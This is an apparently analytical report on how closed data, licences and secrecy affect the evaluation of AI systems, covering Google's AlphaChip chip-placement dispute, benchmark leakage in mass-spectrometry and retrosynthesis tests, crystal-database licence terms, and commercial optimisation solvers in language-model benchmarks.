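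Markov's criticisms focus more on the 2021 paper. Mirhoseini and colleagues left the 48 hours of pre-training out of their claim of "under six hours". They reported no final chip measurements for simulated annealing. They also gave RePlAce a simplified design with the cells already grouped, although RePlAce's developers had built it to place millions of separate components. Markov also argues that a coarse grid forces small macros apart. On one old IBM circuit, the reinforcement-learning layout needed 60% more wire than RePlAce's.

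That example comes from "Stronger Baselines", a study by a second team at Google. The team tested 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits and concluded that a well-built version of simulated annealing beat the AI. Google did not approve the study for publication. Unlike the San Diego group, the team had access to TPU blocks, so its evidence could have been especially valuable.

Goldie and colleagues write that an independent committee at Google found that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. They also say they gave the committee short scripts that improved the AI's results enough to beat the study's simulated annealing by showing much better performance. Outsiders can check the results on the IBM circuits but not on the TPU blocks, so they can't tell which team was right about the designs that matter most to the 2021 claim.

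Both sides have a stake in this dispute. The Google researchers are defending their own method. Cheng and Kahng helped write RePlAce, one of the programs that Google claimed to beat. Goldie and colleagues say that Markov co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" but presented it as a separate evaluation without disclosing his role. They also say that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing tools.

Markov also cites allegations of research misconduct from a former Google employee's lawsuit against the company. Goldie and colleagues deny them, and quote a court declaration that the employee told a Google investigator he had no evidence of fraud. *Nature* investigated the paper and published an addendum in 2024. It told the authors there was "little that actually needs correcting", but Markov was not persuaded. The addendum contained results for one more confidential TPU block, which outsiders could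 not check either.

### Google's objections and the updated tests

Goldie and colleagues objected mainly that the San Diego group did not pre-train the AI in its 2023 study. They compared this to judging AlphaGo, Google's Go-playing program, before it had seen a game of Go. In their own tests on Ariane, an agent without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six.

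The update tests Google's pre-trained model directly and finds that pre-training helps in some cases. It cut AlphaChip's wirelength by 31% on BlackParrot in the 45-nanometre library. It also let AlphaChip finish a version of Ariane with 532 macros, on which training from scratch had failed. However, the group found that pre-training gave no speed advantage on the ordinary version of Ariane. Simulated annealing and the human experts still did better than pre-trained AlphaChip on most measures.

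The San Diego group's tests with pre-training answer the complaint that it left this step out, but they don't reproduce how Google uses the method. Google DeepMind says it pre-trains AlphaChip on blocks from earlier TPUs before using it to place blocks for the next one. The San Diego group had no comparable family of designs. For its own pre-training, it used flipped, shifted or smaller versions of the target design, and the resulting model was worse than Google's. For MemPool Group in the 45-nanometre library, pre-training succeeded with three or four variants but failed with seven and with both sets of five. An outsider can't tell whether Google would have had the same trouble with 20 real TPU blocks.

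The secrecy also makes Google's results harder to defend. Markov points out that nobody outside the company can check which circuits it used to pre-train the model. If Ariane was one of them, AlphaChip's results on that design would look too good. Goldie and colleagues deny any contamination and note that Markov has no evidence of it. Google could settle the matter by releasing the pre-training blocks.

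Goldie and colleagues also objected that the 2023 study used too little computing power, with 26 programs collecting experience for the agent instead of 512, and 8 graphics processors instead of 16. The update raises the number of collectors to 256 and keeps the 8 processors. Cheng and colleagues defend this with an earlier paper by Google researchers, who recommended a similar setup and found that more collectors mainly saved time. The best evidence for their side is a test on Google's own version of Ariane, in which the San Diego group got a proxy cost of 0.761 from AlphaChip, better than Google's published 0.787. Bad configuration is therefore unlikely to explain AlphaChip's losses.

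The third objection was that the group had stopped training too early. In the update, it doubled the usual number of training rounds to 400 and normally restarted failed runs at least twice. It also found that one of two identical runs on the same machine could succeed while the other failed. The objection is now weak, although another run could still produce a better result.

The objection about older manufacturing processes is harder to answer. Goldie and colleagues explain that factories often print the finest layers in several steps, which makes wiring problems appear in less crowded layouts. The proxy's weights might therefore need to differ for older processes. Markov replies that wirelength scales with the layout, so it is a fair test for any process. That is true of the wirelength estimate, but the Google researchers' argument is about congestion.

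The ASAP7 results are only a partial answer, because no real factory uses that process. The group also used Google's 7-nanometre Ariane, the only real design of this kind that Google has made public. Simulated annealing needed 14% less wire than AlphaChip, and Cadence's placer needed 21% less. AlphaChip's wire length was within 1% of the human layout's, which is consistent with Google's more modest claim that its layouts are "comparable" to human ones. But these lengths are estimates made before routing. Google's file lacks the data for a full layout, so nobody outside the company can use it to determine which layout would be fastest.

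Goldie and colleagues thought it unfair to compare their method with commercial software released years later, so Cheng and colleagues also tested the 2019 version of Cadence's placer. On Ariane in ASAP7, its layout used 13% less wire than AlphaChip's but had slightly worse total slack. Cadence therefore already had a competitive tool before the 2021 paper came out, at least for this design.

The Google researchers also had trouble reproducing the critics' work. They say they asked more than ten times for the gate-level designs behind the 2023 results and never received them. Some of those inputs can no longer be regenerated exactly, because the program that grouped the cells gave a different result each time. The updated version fixes the random seed, and the critics state that all their code, scripts and data are public, although this can't include GlobalFoundries' confidential files. Several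 outside researchers have since replicated the critics' simulated annealing results. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no published outside reproduction of Google's 2021 claims.

### Production chips

Google's strongest evidence is that it manufactures chips with AlphaChip's layouts. Goldie and colleagues count 10 layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in the next generation, Trillium. Google's Axion processors contain seven more, and the chip company MediaTek says it extended the method for its own products. Goldie and colleagues argue that Google would not put inferior layouts into a multi-billion-dollar project to protect a research paper.

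That argument is reasonable, and no test on open designs can refute it. It shows that Google's engineers found the layouts good enough to manufacture and probably preferred them to the alternatives they had. But outsiders can't learn from it how strong those alternatives were, how much computing time the layouts took, or whether the updated simulated annealing would have done better on the same blocks.

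In May 2020, the Google researchers compared AlphaChip directly with two leading commercial placers by giving engineers layouts of 20 TPU blocks without saying which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one placer on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. Against the other, it won on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. The researchers don't name either product because, they say, "standard licensing agreements" forbid public comparisons. Some database papers similarly compare products under invented names.

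This was an internal study by people with a stake in the outcome, although the engineers who ranked the layouts didn't know which method had produced each one. It also contradicts the San Diego group's results, in which Cadence's placer usually needed less wire than AlphaChip. The difference might come from the TPU designs, Google's specialised pre-training, the settings of the commercial tools or improvements in those tools after 2020. Outsiders can't test any of these explanations without the blocks, and they don't know whether one of the unnamed products was Cadence's.

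### Licences or secrecy

If Cadence, Synopsys and the foundries dropped all their restrictions, Google could name the commercial placers in its 2020 study, the San Diego group could print its 12-nanometre results in ordinary units, and anyone could run the final measurements. But outsiders still couldn't repeat the five comparisons in the 2021 paper, or the pre-training behind them, without access to Google's TPU blocks.

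If Google released the blocks but the licences stayed as they were, a university with Cadence or Synopsys tools and access to the right manufacturing data could rerun the main experiment. Few universities have both, but one or two independent groups might be enough to settle the central question.

Most of the dispute therefore comes from Google's secrecy. Google understandably protected its chip designs, parts of which may contain a foundry's confidential data that it has no right to publish. But that doesn't explain everything it held back. The San Diego group rebuilt the two compiled programs without any TPU data, which suggests Google could have released their source code. It could also have published the code for its simulated annealing baseline, or versions of the TPU blocks with the sensitive details removed, as Markov suggests.

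Licences matter more to the narrower question of how AlphaChip performs on open designs. Outsiders can already obtain the agent, the pre-trained model, the 45-nanometre and ASAP7 designs and the competing simulated annealing code. For that comparison, the main thing they still need from a vendor is the tool that measures the finished layout.

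## Closed data in chemistry and materials science

Google's private TPU blocks are data rather than software. Closed data is also common in chemistry and materials science, where publishers and data centres sell subscriptions to many of the best collections of measurements.

Someone with a licence for a synthesis tool can feed it circuits and see its output, even without the source code. It is much harder to tell from a finished AI which molecules it was trained on. Outsiders can't rebuild the AI if its training examples are closed, and they can't look for mistakes in the test questions if those are closed. If either set is closed, they can't check whether some of the test questions were also in the training data.

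### How hidden overlap raises a score

Suppose a test asks two AIs to identify 100 molecules. Each AI can identify 30% of the molecules it has never met and 90% of those it met in training. Company A trained its AI on a public collection that contains none of the 100. Company B used a private collection that happens to contain 20 of them. Their expected scores are:

- A: 0.30 × 100 = 30
- B: 0.90 × 20 + 0.30 × 80 = 18 + 24 = 42

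B's AI scores 12 points higher, although it is no better at identifying new molecules. Anyone with B's training list could exclude the 20 test molecules that appear on it and find that B's AI identified 24 of the other 80, or 30%, the same as the other AI's score. Without the list, nobody outside B can tell whether its 42% reflects a better AI.

Removing exact copies may not be enough. A drug and a version of it with one extra carbon atom are different molecules, so a search for duplicates would miss the pair, but an AI that remembers one has most of the answer for the other. Chemists therefore also measure how similar two molecules are. The MCES (maximum common edge subgraph) distance counts the bonds that two molecules don't share. If one molecule has 20 bonds, the other has 22, and their largest common structure has 15, the distance is 20 + 22 − 2 × 15 = 12.

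### Identifying molecules from mass spectra

A mass spectrometer gives molecules an electric charge, breaks them into fragments, and records the mass-to-charge ratio and abundance of each kind of fragment. Chemists can often identify a substance by matching this pattern, called a spectrum, to one in a library. AI developers need such libraries to train models that they hope will identify substances no library contains.

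Many machine-learning studies of mass spectra have used the spectral library from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST (2023), that year's release has 2.4 million spectra of 51,501 compounds, which the institute measured and evaluated itself. Many laboratories could afford the $2,850 price listed in Diablo Analytical's *NIST 23 Full Mass Spectral Library (New License)*, but the limits on what a buyer can share are a bigger difficulty. *Neural Graph Matching Improves Retrieval Augmented Generation in Molecular Machine Learning* (2025) states that its code will be available to everyone, but its trained model will be available only to research groups that have bought a NIST licence.

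Researchers also use different parts of the NIST library. *Efficiently predicting high resolution mass spectra with graph neural networks* (2023) kept only molecules that had gained or lost a proton, excluded anything heavier than 1,000 daltons, and set aside 10% of the data for testing. *MassFormer* (2021) kept only positively charged ions, but included more kinds of them. The two papers' NIST scores therefore come from different tests, and only a licence holder could rebuild either one. *MassFormer* also tested on the public MoNA collection. Anyone can get those spectra, but only a NIST customer can check how many of the same molecules are in the training library.

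In 2024, Roman Bushuiev and colleagues released MassSpecGym, an open benchmark with fixed training and test sets. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (Liu, Bushuiev and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. In one task, the AI predicts a spectrum from a molecule. In the retrieval task, it must pick the molecule that matches a spectrum from a list of candidates. In the generation task, it must write out the structure without a list. To make memorising less useful, the benchmark's creators aimed for a maximum common edge subgraph (MCES) distance of at least 10 between test molecules and training molecules.

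The retrieval and generation tasks each come in two versions, one with the chemical formula and one without. In the harder version of retrieval, limiting the candidates to those with the right formula raises the accuracy of a random guess from 0.43% to 12.98%.

These are scores from the corrected leaderboards for the easier version, which cover methods that first reported results before May 2026:

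| Task | Method | First answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Random guess | 3.06% |
| Retrieval | MIST, without simulated spectra | 9.57% |
| Retrieval | FLARE | 22.66% |
| Retrieval | GLACIER | 39.47% |
| Retrieval | MIST, with simulated spectra | 40.31% |
| Generation | DiffMS | 2.30% |
| Generation | MIST with MolForge | 3.29% |
| Generation | FRIGID | 9.05% |

The top two retrieval methods are effectively tied, but GLACIER is ahead when the right molecule only has to be among the first five answers (63.50% against 58.87%). Generating the molecule is still very hard, even when the formula is given.

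### Faults that an open benchmark exposed

Although MassSpecGym's data is open, Liu and colleagues found evaluation problems in at least 18 of the 26 papers that reported scores on the benchmark in its first year. The openness did let them work out what had gone wrong and how much it affected the results.

One fault in the MassSpecGym benchmark was that it formatted its molecules inconsistently. It used SMILES, a text notation that allows several spellings of the same molecule. The correct answers kept the formatting of their source databases, while the wrong candidates were all in one standard style. An AI that saw only this text, and no spectra, picked the right molecule 99.66% of the time. Once every molecule was in the standard style, its accuracy fell to 8.20%.

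Another shortcut is harder to remove. The wrong candidates come from PubChem, a huge public database, and taking the first candidate in PubChem's default order gives the right answer 49.98% of the time. The molecules people have measured tend to be common or easy to make, so they differ from a typical PubChem entry. In *Confronting spurious evaluations of computational methods in small molecule mass spectrometry*, Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a trivial model could do well on existing benchmarks by exploiting this difference, without using the spectra. They propose using another AI to generate wrong candidates that look like the molecules people measure.

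Liu and colleagues showed how test answers can leak through a helper program. MIST can learn from both real spectra and spectra simulated by GLACIER. MIST scored 40.31% when GLACIER had learned only from the training set and simulated no test molecules, and 47.01% when GLACIER had also learned from the test set and simulated the test molecules. A full list of the real spectra used to train MIST would not reveal this overlap.

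Near copies of test molecules in the training data also mattered. In one case, an AI had a poor description of the target molecule but still named it exactly by slightly changing an almost identical molecule from its training data. FRIGID's developers excluded exact copies of the test molecules, but they trained one component on simulated spectra of molecules chosen for their resemblance to the test set. FRIGID originally scored 18.29%, but it scored 9.05% with a replacement component that did not have this problem.

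The largest correction to a generation score was for MIST with MolForge, which fell from 31.75% to 3.29%. Several research groups had reused a trained copy of MIST that gave suspiciously good results. Liu and colleagues found a bug in how it handled spectra in batches, and running them one at a time cut the score to 10.73%. Using a newly trained MIST lowered it to 3.29%. The old copy's results looked like those of a model that had seen test data, but the auditors could not reproduce them from the published instructions.

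Several of the auditors helped build MassSpecGym or systems near the top of its leaderboards, so they were not neutral. Still, their corrections halved the score of FRIGID, which some of them had developed, and they released code that others can use to check the changes. A similar audit of a test built from the NIST library would require a licence.

### Planning chemical syntheses

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards from it, a method called retrosynthesis. A one-step model suggests reactions that would produce the target. A search program then applies the model to the ingredients of those reactions, and repeats this until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy.

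The licensed reaction collections are much larger than the public ones. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* puts Elsevier's Reaxys at more than 56 million reactions and NextMove Software's Pistachio at 13.3 million. The main public source is a set of reactions from US patents, usually called USPTO after the patent office. *The consolidation of open-source computer-assisted chemical synthesis data into a comprehensive database* combined the open data and obtained 2.45 million usable reactions.

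Maziarz, Tripp and colleagues (2023), in *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus*, tested eight one-step models on both kinds of data. The models had learned from USPTO-50K, a small public set. The researchers checked how often the reaction recorded in the database was among a model's first 50 suggestions. On USPTO-50K's own test questions, the figure was close to 100%. On Pistachio, all eight models were below 55%. (The researchers had cleaned the Pistachio data and tried to limit its overlap with the training set.)

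A chemist who saw only the public result would therefore expect far too much from these models on a wider range of molecules. However, the models ranked in much the same order on both datasets, so the public test may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know which of two methods is better.

Training on the licensed data probably helps. On Pistachio, the best of the eight models included the recorded reaction in its first five suggestions about 45% of the time. Maziarz and colleagues cite another group's figure of 66.1% for a model trained on Pistachio itself, but warn that the two groups prepared the data differently. The comparison also doesn't show whether any gain comes from Pistachio's particular reactions or from having more of them.

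A more recent comparison covers whole routes. *Reaction precedents extend retrosynthetic prediction beyond training coverage* (2026) ran one search program with five different one-step models on three sets of target molecules. These are the percentages of targets solved with the largest search budget:

| One-step model | Pistachio Hard | USPTO-190 | PatMol-150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RXNGraphormer | 36.00 | 31.05 | 23.33 |
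| The program's default | 69.00 | 43.16 | 52.00 |
| RSGPT | 79.00 | 61.05 | 68.00 |
| RetroStepLM-Direct | 84.00 | 85.26 | 84.00 |
| RetroStepLM-RAG | 92.00 | 92.11 | 86.00 |

The models again rank in the same order on every benchmark, but the gaps between them vary. The default model is 23 points behind the best one on Pistachio Hard and 49 points behind on USPTO-190. A solved target is also not necessarily a molecule that anyone could make. Maziarz and colleagues point out that a one-step model can "solve" more targets by suggesting unrealistic reactions.

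Worries about hidden overlap between training and test data have already stopped researchers from running one test. *Tango**, a 2025 paper on planning synthesis routes from a chosen starting material, left out PaRoutes, a public collection of 10,000 routes, because it used older models whose Pistachio-based training sets were "undefined". According to *Models Matter* (2023), Pistachio includes the whole training set that goes with PaRoutes, so it may well contain the test routes too. Anyone with a Pistachio licence could search the database for those routes, but that would not show which of them the older models had learned from.

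*Models Matter* used a collection of 18 million reactions at the drug company AstraZeneca. The collection combines the Reaxys and Pistachio databases with the company's own laboratory notebooks, so even a researcher who paid for both couldn't rebuild it.

Readers may not be able to tell from a program's name which data it was trained on. *DeepRetro* (2025) used two versions of the planning program AiZynthFinder, one with the original developers' USPTO models and one that the researchers trained on Pistachio, so a score for "AiZynthFinder" could come from either.

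Researchers who use licensed reaction data can still share much of their work. *Quantifying the failure modes of current one-step retrosynthesis models*, from June 2026, used USPTO, Pistachio and data from CAS, a division of the American Chemical Society. The team released its trained models, code and data splits, and told readers where to license Pistachio. Outsiders can at least test the models on new molecules, which they can't do if a company publishes only a score.

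### What the crystal databases allow

Crystallographers work out where the atoms sit in a solid and deposit the results in databases. The Cambridge Structural Database (CSD) covers organic and metal-organic structures, and the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) covers inorganic ones. Both would be good sources of test questions for an AI that predicts structures or properties, but their licence terms make them awkward to use this way.

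The Cambridge Crystallographic Data Centre (CCDC), the charity that runs the CSD, has become stricter about AI. Its March 2025 help page, *Can I redistribute data from the CSD?*, allowed customers with a full paid licence to use the data to train "algorithms and models". By August 2026, CCDC's *Licence Terms* banned this unless CCDC agreed to it separately. The terms' definition of an "AI System" covers any software that processes content with "machine learning or similar techniques", so it seems to include a small statistical model on a student's laptop as well as a chatbot.

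| Activity | CSD, standard terms | ICSD, standard terms |
|---|---|---|
| Train an AI on the data | Only with CCDC's agreement | No clause on AI, but a ban on text mining and automatic downloads |
| Show the data to an existing AI | Temporarily, under conditions | No specific clause |
| Publish records | Up to 100 entries in a research paper | Up to 20 records |
| Download records | For uses that the licence permits | Up to 20,000 for a department or campus |

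The CSD's exception for temporary use would let a licence holder test an existing AI on CSD structures if the AI's provider does not train on them, only the licence holder's own staff and students use the system, and nobody builds a searchable index from the data. A university could probably meet these conditions by running a model on its own computers. An ordinary public chatbot account would be less likely to qualify, because the terms require an "enterprise-grade agreement" with an outside provider.

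The evaluator would then have trouble publishing the test, because a set of 1,000 structures is ten times the limit for a paper. But the terms let researchers publish the database's entry identifiers, so a benchmark could be a list of identifiers that other licence holders look up. CCDC can withdraw this permission if it thinks people are using it to copy valuable parts of the database. CCDC also offers a free collection of metal-organic frameworks, a family of porous crystals, for non-commercial research. An evaluator could build a more open test from this collection, though only for one type of material.

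The *ICSD License Agreement* (2021) from FIZ Karlsruhe, the German institute that runs the ICSD, does not mention AI. It bans text mining and automatic downloads except where mandatory law overrides the ban, so what a researcher may do could depend on the country. FIZ Karlsruhe's *Allgemeine Geschäftsbedingungen* for 2023 to 2025 keep the ban and the same limits. These are standard terms, and CCDC's *Licence and Support Agreements* page warns that an individual customer's agreement may differ.

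### How Matbench Discovery separates its entries

Materials scientists can avoid these licences by testing AI on calculated structures instead of measured ones. *Matbench Discovery* (Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues, 2023) does this with public training and test sets. The correct answers come from quantum-mechanical calculations, though some programs for such calculations need licences of their own.

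The AI starts with 257,487 computer-generated crystals and predicts which would be stable. The leaderboard also scores how closely the AI reproduces the arrangement of the atoms and, for 103 structures, how well it predicts heat flow.

The leaderboard's "compliant" group is for models trained only on the public dataset MPtrj or parts of it. According to *Training a Foundation Model for Materials on a Budget* (2025), this restriction limits data leakage and makes comparisons between methods fairer. It also gives smaller teams a chance to compete. Nequix, the model in that paper, came third among the compliant entries with a fraction of the training compute most others used.

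Outside that group, developers may use any training data. *MatRIS* (2026) reports that most of them train on MPtrj plus two other datasets, OMat24 and sAlex. One such model, AlphaNet, finds 91.0% of the stable crystals, and 85.8% of the crystals it predicts to be stable actually are. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of those two figures, is about 0.883.

A "non-compliant" model may therefore have been trained on public data, and outsiders can check these datasets for overlap with the test crystals. A company's model trained on private calculations would fall in the same group, and readers would have to look up its training data to notice the difference. A separate label for undisclosed data would be more useful to them.

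### Drug-design models that nobody else can run

Isomorphic Labs, a London company that grew out of Google DeepMind, announced a drug-design system called IsoDDE in February 2026. Clinical Laboratory International summarises the company's technical report, which compares IsoDDE with AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's 2024 system for predicting the structures of biological molecules. In the company's tests, IsoDDE did better at predicting how a drug fits into a protein, how an antibody attaches to its target, how strongly a drug binds, and where on a protein a drug could bind.

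Scientific American reported that scientists in the field were impressed, but Isomorphic Labs' 27-page report gives little idea of how to get similar results, and the company is keeping the model private. The company says it has shown only "a subset" of the system's capabilities.

At least one of the tests is public. Dubach's *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* identifies it as Runs N' Poses, a benchmark meant to measure how well an AI handles unfamiliar proteins. If outsiders had IsoDDE's predicted structures for that benchmark, they could compare them with the measured ones and recalculate the score without needing the model or its code.

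That would confirm the score but not how unfamiliar the proteins were to IsoDDE. People who build a benchmark from public structures can only compare its proteins with other public structures. If a drug company trained a model on its own unpublished structure of a closely related protein, the benchmark would still count the protein as unfamiliar. There is no evidence that this happened with IsoDDE, but outsiders can't rule it out.

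A better test would use structures that crystallographers solved after Isomorphic Labs finished training its model. An independent group could send the company the proteins and drugs, collect its predictions, and only then publish the measured structures. This would work even if the company never revealed its training data, as long as it had not privately measured the same structures. The test would also need enough targets that a few familiar ones could not decide the result.

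Isomorphic Labs says it uses IsoDDE every day to develop drugs, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI drug discovery spinoff Isomorphic Labs claims major leap*. As with Google's use of AlphaChip, outsiders can't tell from this how much better the system is than the alternatives.

### Who pays for good data

A good argument for closed databases is that somebody has to pay the people who check the data. CCDC (2023) says in its accounts that each structure in the CSD is checked both automatically and by expert chemists, crystallographers and data analysts. CCDC's *Access Structures Terms of Use* explains that subscriptions to the CSD and the ICSD also let scientists deposit and preserve structures free of charge. If both databases became free, that work would need another source of money.

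Paid mass spectrometry data can be more complete than free data. About half of MassSpecGym's test spectra don't record the collision energy, which is how hard the instrument hit the molecule, so Liu and colleagues had to estimate it for two of the methods they tested. *Neural Graph Matching Improves Retrieval Augmented Generation in Molecular Machine Learning* describes the 2020 NIST library as the only database that gives the collision energy for every spectrum. Careful curation should also catch problems like the inconsistent SMILES formatting.

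Curated data can still be open. In 2026, Gupta, Qiang and colleagues published Spectraverse, a cleaned and standardised collection of spectral libraries, which *MS-AGG* (2026) cites alongside MassSpecGym. The cost of curation is a better reason to charge for a database than to stop customers from publishing a test built from a few hundred of its entries. Few CSD subscribers would cancel because such a small part of the database was free.

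The other argument for closed data is that an AI can't have memorised measurements that nobody has published. *Chemist-aligned retrosynthesis by ensembling diverse inductive bias models* (2024) calls testing on data from a later period than the training data the "gold standard" in chemistry, because this is closest to how people will use the model. Private measurements can serve the same purpose, provided that the molecules are also new. An unpublished spectrum of caffeine, for example, would be a poor test of whether an AI can identify an unknown substance. But new spectral libraries often contain mostly commercially available compounds that other libraries already include.

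### When to trust a private test

A private test set deserves more trust than a public one if the AI's developers could not have seen the answers and the people who hold the answers don't benefit from a high score. A university that measures 200 new molecules and tests several companies' models on them meets both conditions. A company that reports its own model's score on its own unpublished data meets neither, even if it is honest. An old public benchmark would usually be better evidence than that score, because outsiders could check the benchmark for faults.

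Keeping a test private protects it from memorisation but does not fix flaws in its design. If MassSpecGym had been private, its formatting fault would have been just as easy for an AI to exploit and much harder for outsiders to notice. The organisers of a private test therefore need to look for such shortcuts themselves. Liu and colleagues recommend replacing every spectrum with the same constant value and running the AI again. If the score stays high, the AI is not using the spectra. The organisers could publish that result without revealing any questions.

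They could also report separate scores for molecules that are similar to known ones and molecules that are not. In the invented example, B's AI would score 90% on the familiar molecules and 30% on the rest, so readers would see where its lead came from. But this requires a training list, or at least a developer willing to run the comparison and an outsider who can check it.

Organisers can get some of the benefits of both kinds of test by keeping the answers secret only until predictions have been submitted. Chemists have run CASMI, a blind contest for identifying molecules, six times since 2012. Its schedule has been too irregular for developers who want to measure progress continuously, so they still need a public benchmark such as MassSpecGym between contests.

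## Licensed solvers, simulators and compilers in other engineering fields

Companies use optimisation software to plan deliveries, schedule staff and allocate scarce resources. In the optimisation benchmarks mentioned earlier, an AI turns such a problem into equations and code, and a solver finds the best answer. Gurobi, IBM's CPLEX, FICO's Xpress and COPT are commercial solvers, while HiGHS, SCIP and CBC are open source.

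A licensed solver should be easier to replace than a licensed synthesis tool, because two solvers that finish the same optimisation problem should report the same best value, while two synthesis tools can build different circuits from the same Verilog. The choice of solver can still determine whether an answer passes, because benchmarks set time limits, free licences cap problem size, and some AI models can write code for one solver but not another.

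### How a solver scores an answer

Guan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Model Optimization Problems from Solver Outcomes*, give a small example. A golf course must move at least 80 guests with as few carts as possible. A golf cart carries four guests and a pull cart carries one, and at most 60% of the carts can be golf carts. For x golf carts and y pull carts, the AI should write:

minimise x + y, where 4x + y ≥ 80, x ≤ 0.6(x + y), and x and y are whole numbers.

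A solver usually starts by ignoring the whole-number rule. The best mix is then 60% golf carts, which averages 2.8 guests per cart, so the course needs 80 / 2.8 ≈ 28.57 carts. No real plan can use fewer, so the answer is at least 29. Seventeen golf carts and 12 pull carts carry 68 + 12 = 80 guests, which proves that 29 is the minimum. Any sound solver, free or paid, will return 29.

The benchmark then compares the AI's value with the correct one. For a problem this small, the error allowed in that comparison affects the result more than the choice of solver does. Suppose an AI forgets the whole-number rule and reports 28.57, which is 1.5% too low. This answer would pass Guan and colleagues' main tests, which accept errors of up to 5%, but fail under the 1% limit that *OR-Space* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies to business planning tasks.

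A better solver doesn't help when a model misreads the problem, either. In one OR-Space task, an air force has 10 jets for pilot training in the first year and 15 in the second, and each jet can train five pilots a year. The correct answer is 5 × (10 + 15) = 125. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program that ran without errors but maximised the wrong quantity, and the solver reported an optimal value of 25. Every other solver would have returned 25 too, because it was the correct solution to the equations in the program.

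### The same tasks under four solvers

OR-Space tested 20 AI models with two commercial solvers and two open ones. The AI reads business documents and data files and writes its equations with PuLP, an open Python library that can pass the same problem to different solvers. The scoring program then chooses the solver. These are the percentages of 100 tasks passed when the AI had to build an optimization model from scratch, with an asterisk marking each commercial solver.

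| AI model | Gurobi* | COPT* | CBC | HiGHS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 20 | 47.8 | 38.3 | 47.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 73 | 72 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62 | 70 | 64 | 67 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67 | 36 | 54 | 57 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58 | 8 | 66 | 64 |

A researcher without a Gurobi licence could have used CBC and found almost the same average. The biggest gap is between the two commercial solvers, Gurobi and COPT. With 100 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points, so most of the differences for Gemini and Claude could be due to chance, but the other two models' low COPT scores could not. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks third of 20 with Gurobi and twelfth with COPT.

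The OR-Space paper attributes the weaker models' low COPT scores to their having seen less COPT code in training. This explanation fits poorly with the benchmark's instructions, which tell the AI to write solver-neutral code and not to call a solver. Under COPT, GPT-5 mini passed only 12 to 16 of 100 tasks in each of the three sets that involve revising an existing model, compared with 77 to 86 under Gurobi. It seems unlikely that its mathematics got that much worse. Some programs may have contained solver-specific code despite the instructions, or the link between PuLP and COPT may have failed. Solving one saved set of programs with all four solvers would help settle the question, and anyone could do the CBC and HiGHS half for free.

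### Code that fits only one solver

Familiarity with a solver matters when the AI has to write that solver's commands. Guan and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on five sets of problems. It scored between 21% and 66% when it wrote code for Gurobi and 0% on every set when it wrote code for COPT. After the researchers trained it on 100 working COPT programs, its COPT scores rose to between 24% and 87%. The examples probably taught it more about COPT's commands than about mathematics. Testing it only on COPT before that training would have led to a serious underestimate of its ability.

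Training can also tie a model to one solver. The researchers recreated ORLM, a system trained on worked solutions, and it solved 88% of a set of easy problems with Gurobi but none of them when asked for code for OR-Tools, Google's open optimisation package. Their own system, trained only on whether its final answers were right, fell from 88% to 85%. The comparison favours the method they were proposing, but a slightly unfair setup would not explain a drop from 88% to zero.

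In some benchmarks, the prompt itself calls for a licensed tool. The prompt in *OPT-Engine* (2026) tells the AI that it is a Gurobi expert and gives it the first lines of a Gurobi program. An AI that wrote correct equations for HiGHS would not be following the instructions.

*NLData2Opt* (2026) separates the two skills better. It uses a further prompt to convert each answer into AMPL, a modelling language whose interpreter translates equations into a form that solvers accept, and then solves the AMPL version with CBC. This makes the AI's choice of solver less important, but the conversion could introduce a mistake or hide one by correcting it. AMPL is also commercial, so using an open solver does not make the whole scoring process open.

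### When time runs out

Two solvers are certain to agree only if both finish, and benchmarks set very different time limits. Guan and colleagues stop a program after 10 seconds and OR-Space after 120. *MM-OptBench* (2026) allows 1,800 seconds because a correct program may be slower than the reference solution, and a short limit would make slow code look like bad modelling.

*Right Answers, Costly Models* shows how slow correct answers can be to compute. Each of its 561 tasks comes with an expert's solution and a conventional one. On a task about sharing labour between production blocks, GPT-5.5 found the right value, but Gurobi took 236 times as long to solve GPT-5.5's equations as the expert's. On a task about moving departments to new cities, the ratio was 178. If the expert versions had each taken one second, GPT-5.5's would have taken about four minutes on the first task and three on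 the second. Both would fail under OR-Space's time limit but pass under MM-OptBench's.

Across the 11 AI models in that study, the slowest tenth of correctly solved tasks took up roughly 70% of the solver time. Changing the time limit or the solver's speed would therefore affect some tasks far more than others.

Commercial solvers are much faster than open-source ones on hard problems. Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has published comparisons of solvers for decades. His talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (2019, updated March 2026) includes results from 2023 on MIPLIB 2017, a standard collection of 240 problems. With a two-hour limit, the commercial solvers Gurobi and COPT solved 227 and 212 of them, and the open-source solvers HiGHS and CBC solved 159 and 107. HiGHS took almost nine times as long as Gurobi on average.

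At that ratio, a program that Gurobi solves in 20 seconds would take HiGHS about three minutes and exceed a 120-second limit. But the MIPLIB problems are much harder than most AI benchmark tasks, and the OR-Space averages suggest that speed rarely matters on small problems. An evaluator can easily check this by recording timeouts separately from wrong answers. If an open solver never times out, a commercial one would add little to the score.

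### When Gurobi sets the target

*FrontierOR* (2026) uses much larger problems and measures success against the solver Gurobi. It has 180 tasks drawn from research papers, with five large cases each. To succeed, the AI must write a program that finds a valid plan within 1% of Gurobi's value, at least as fast as Gurobi did. Gurobi ran for up to one hour on a single processor core for each case.

In 471 of the 900 cases, Gurobi ran out of time before it could prove that its plan was the best. The median gap between its best plan and its bound in those cases was 24.3%. In the golf example, a gap of about that size would mean that Gurobi had proved the course needs at least 29 carts but had found only a plan with 38. That plan might be close to the best possible or far from it. An AI that matches it has done as well as Gurobi did in an hour, which is useful for a company that already uses Gurobi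 to know, but the AI's plan isn't necessarily good.

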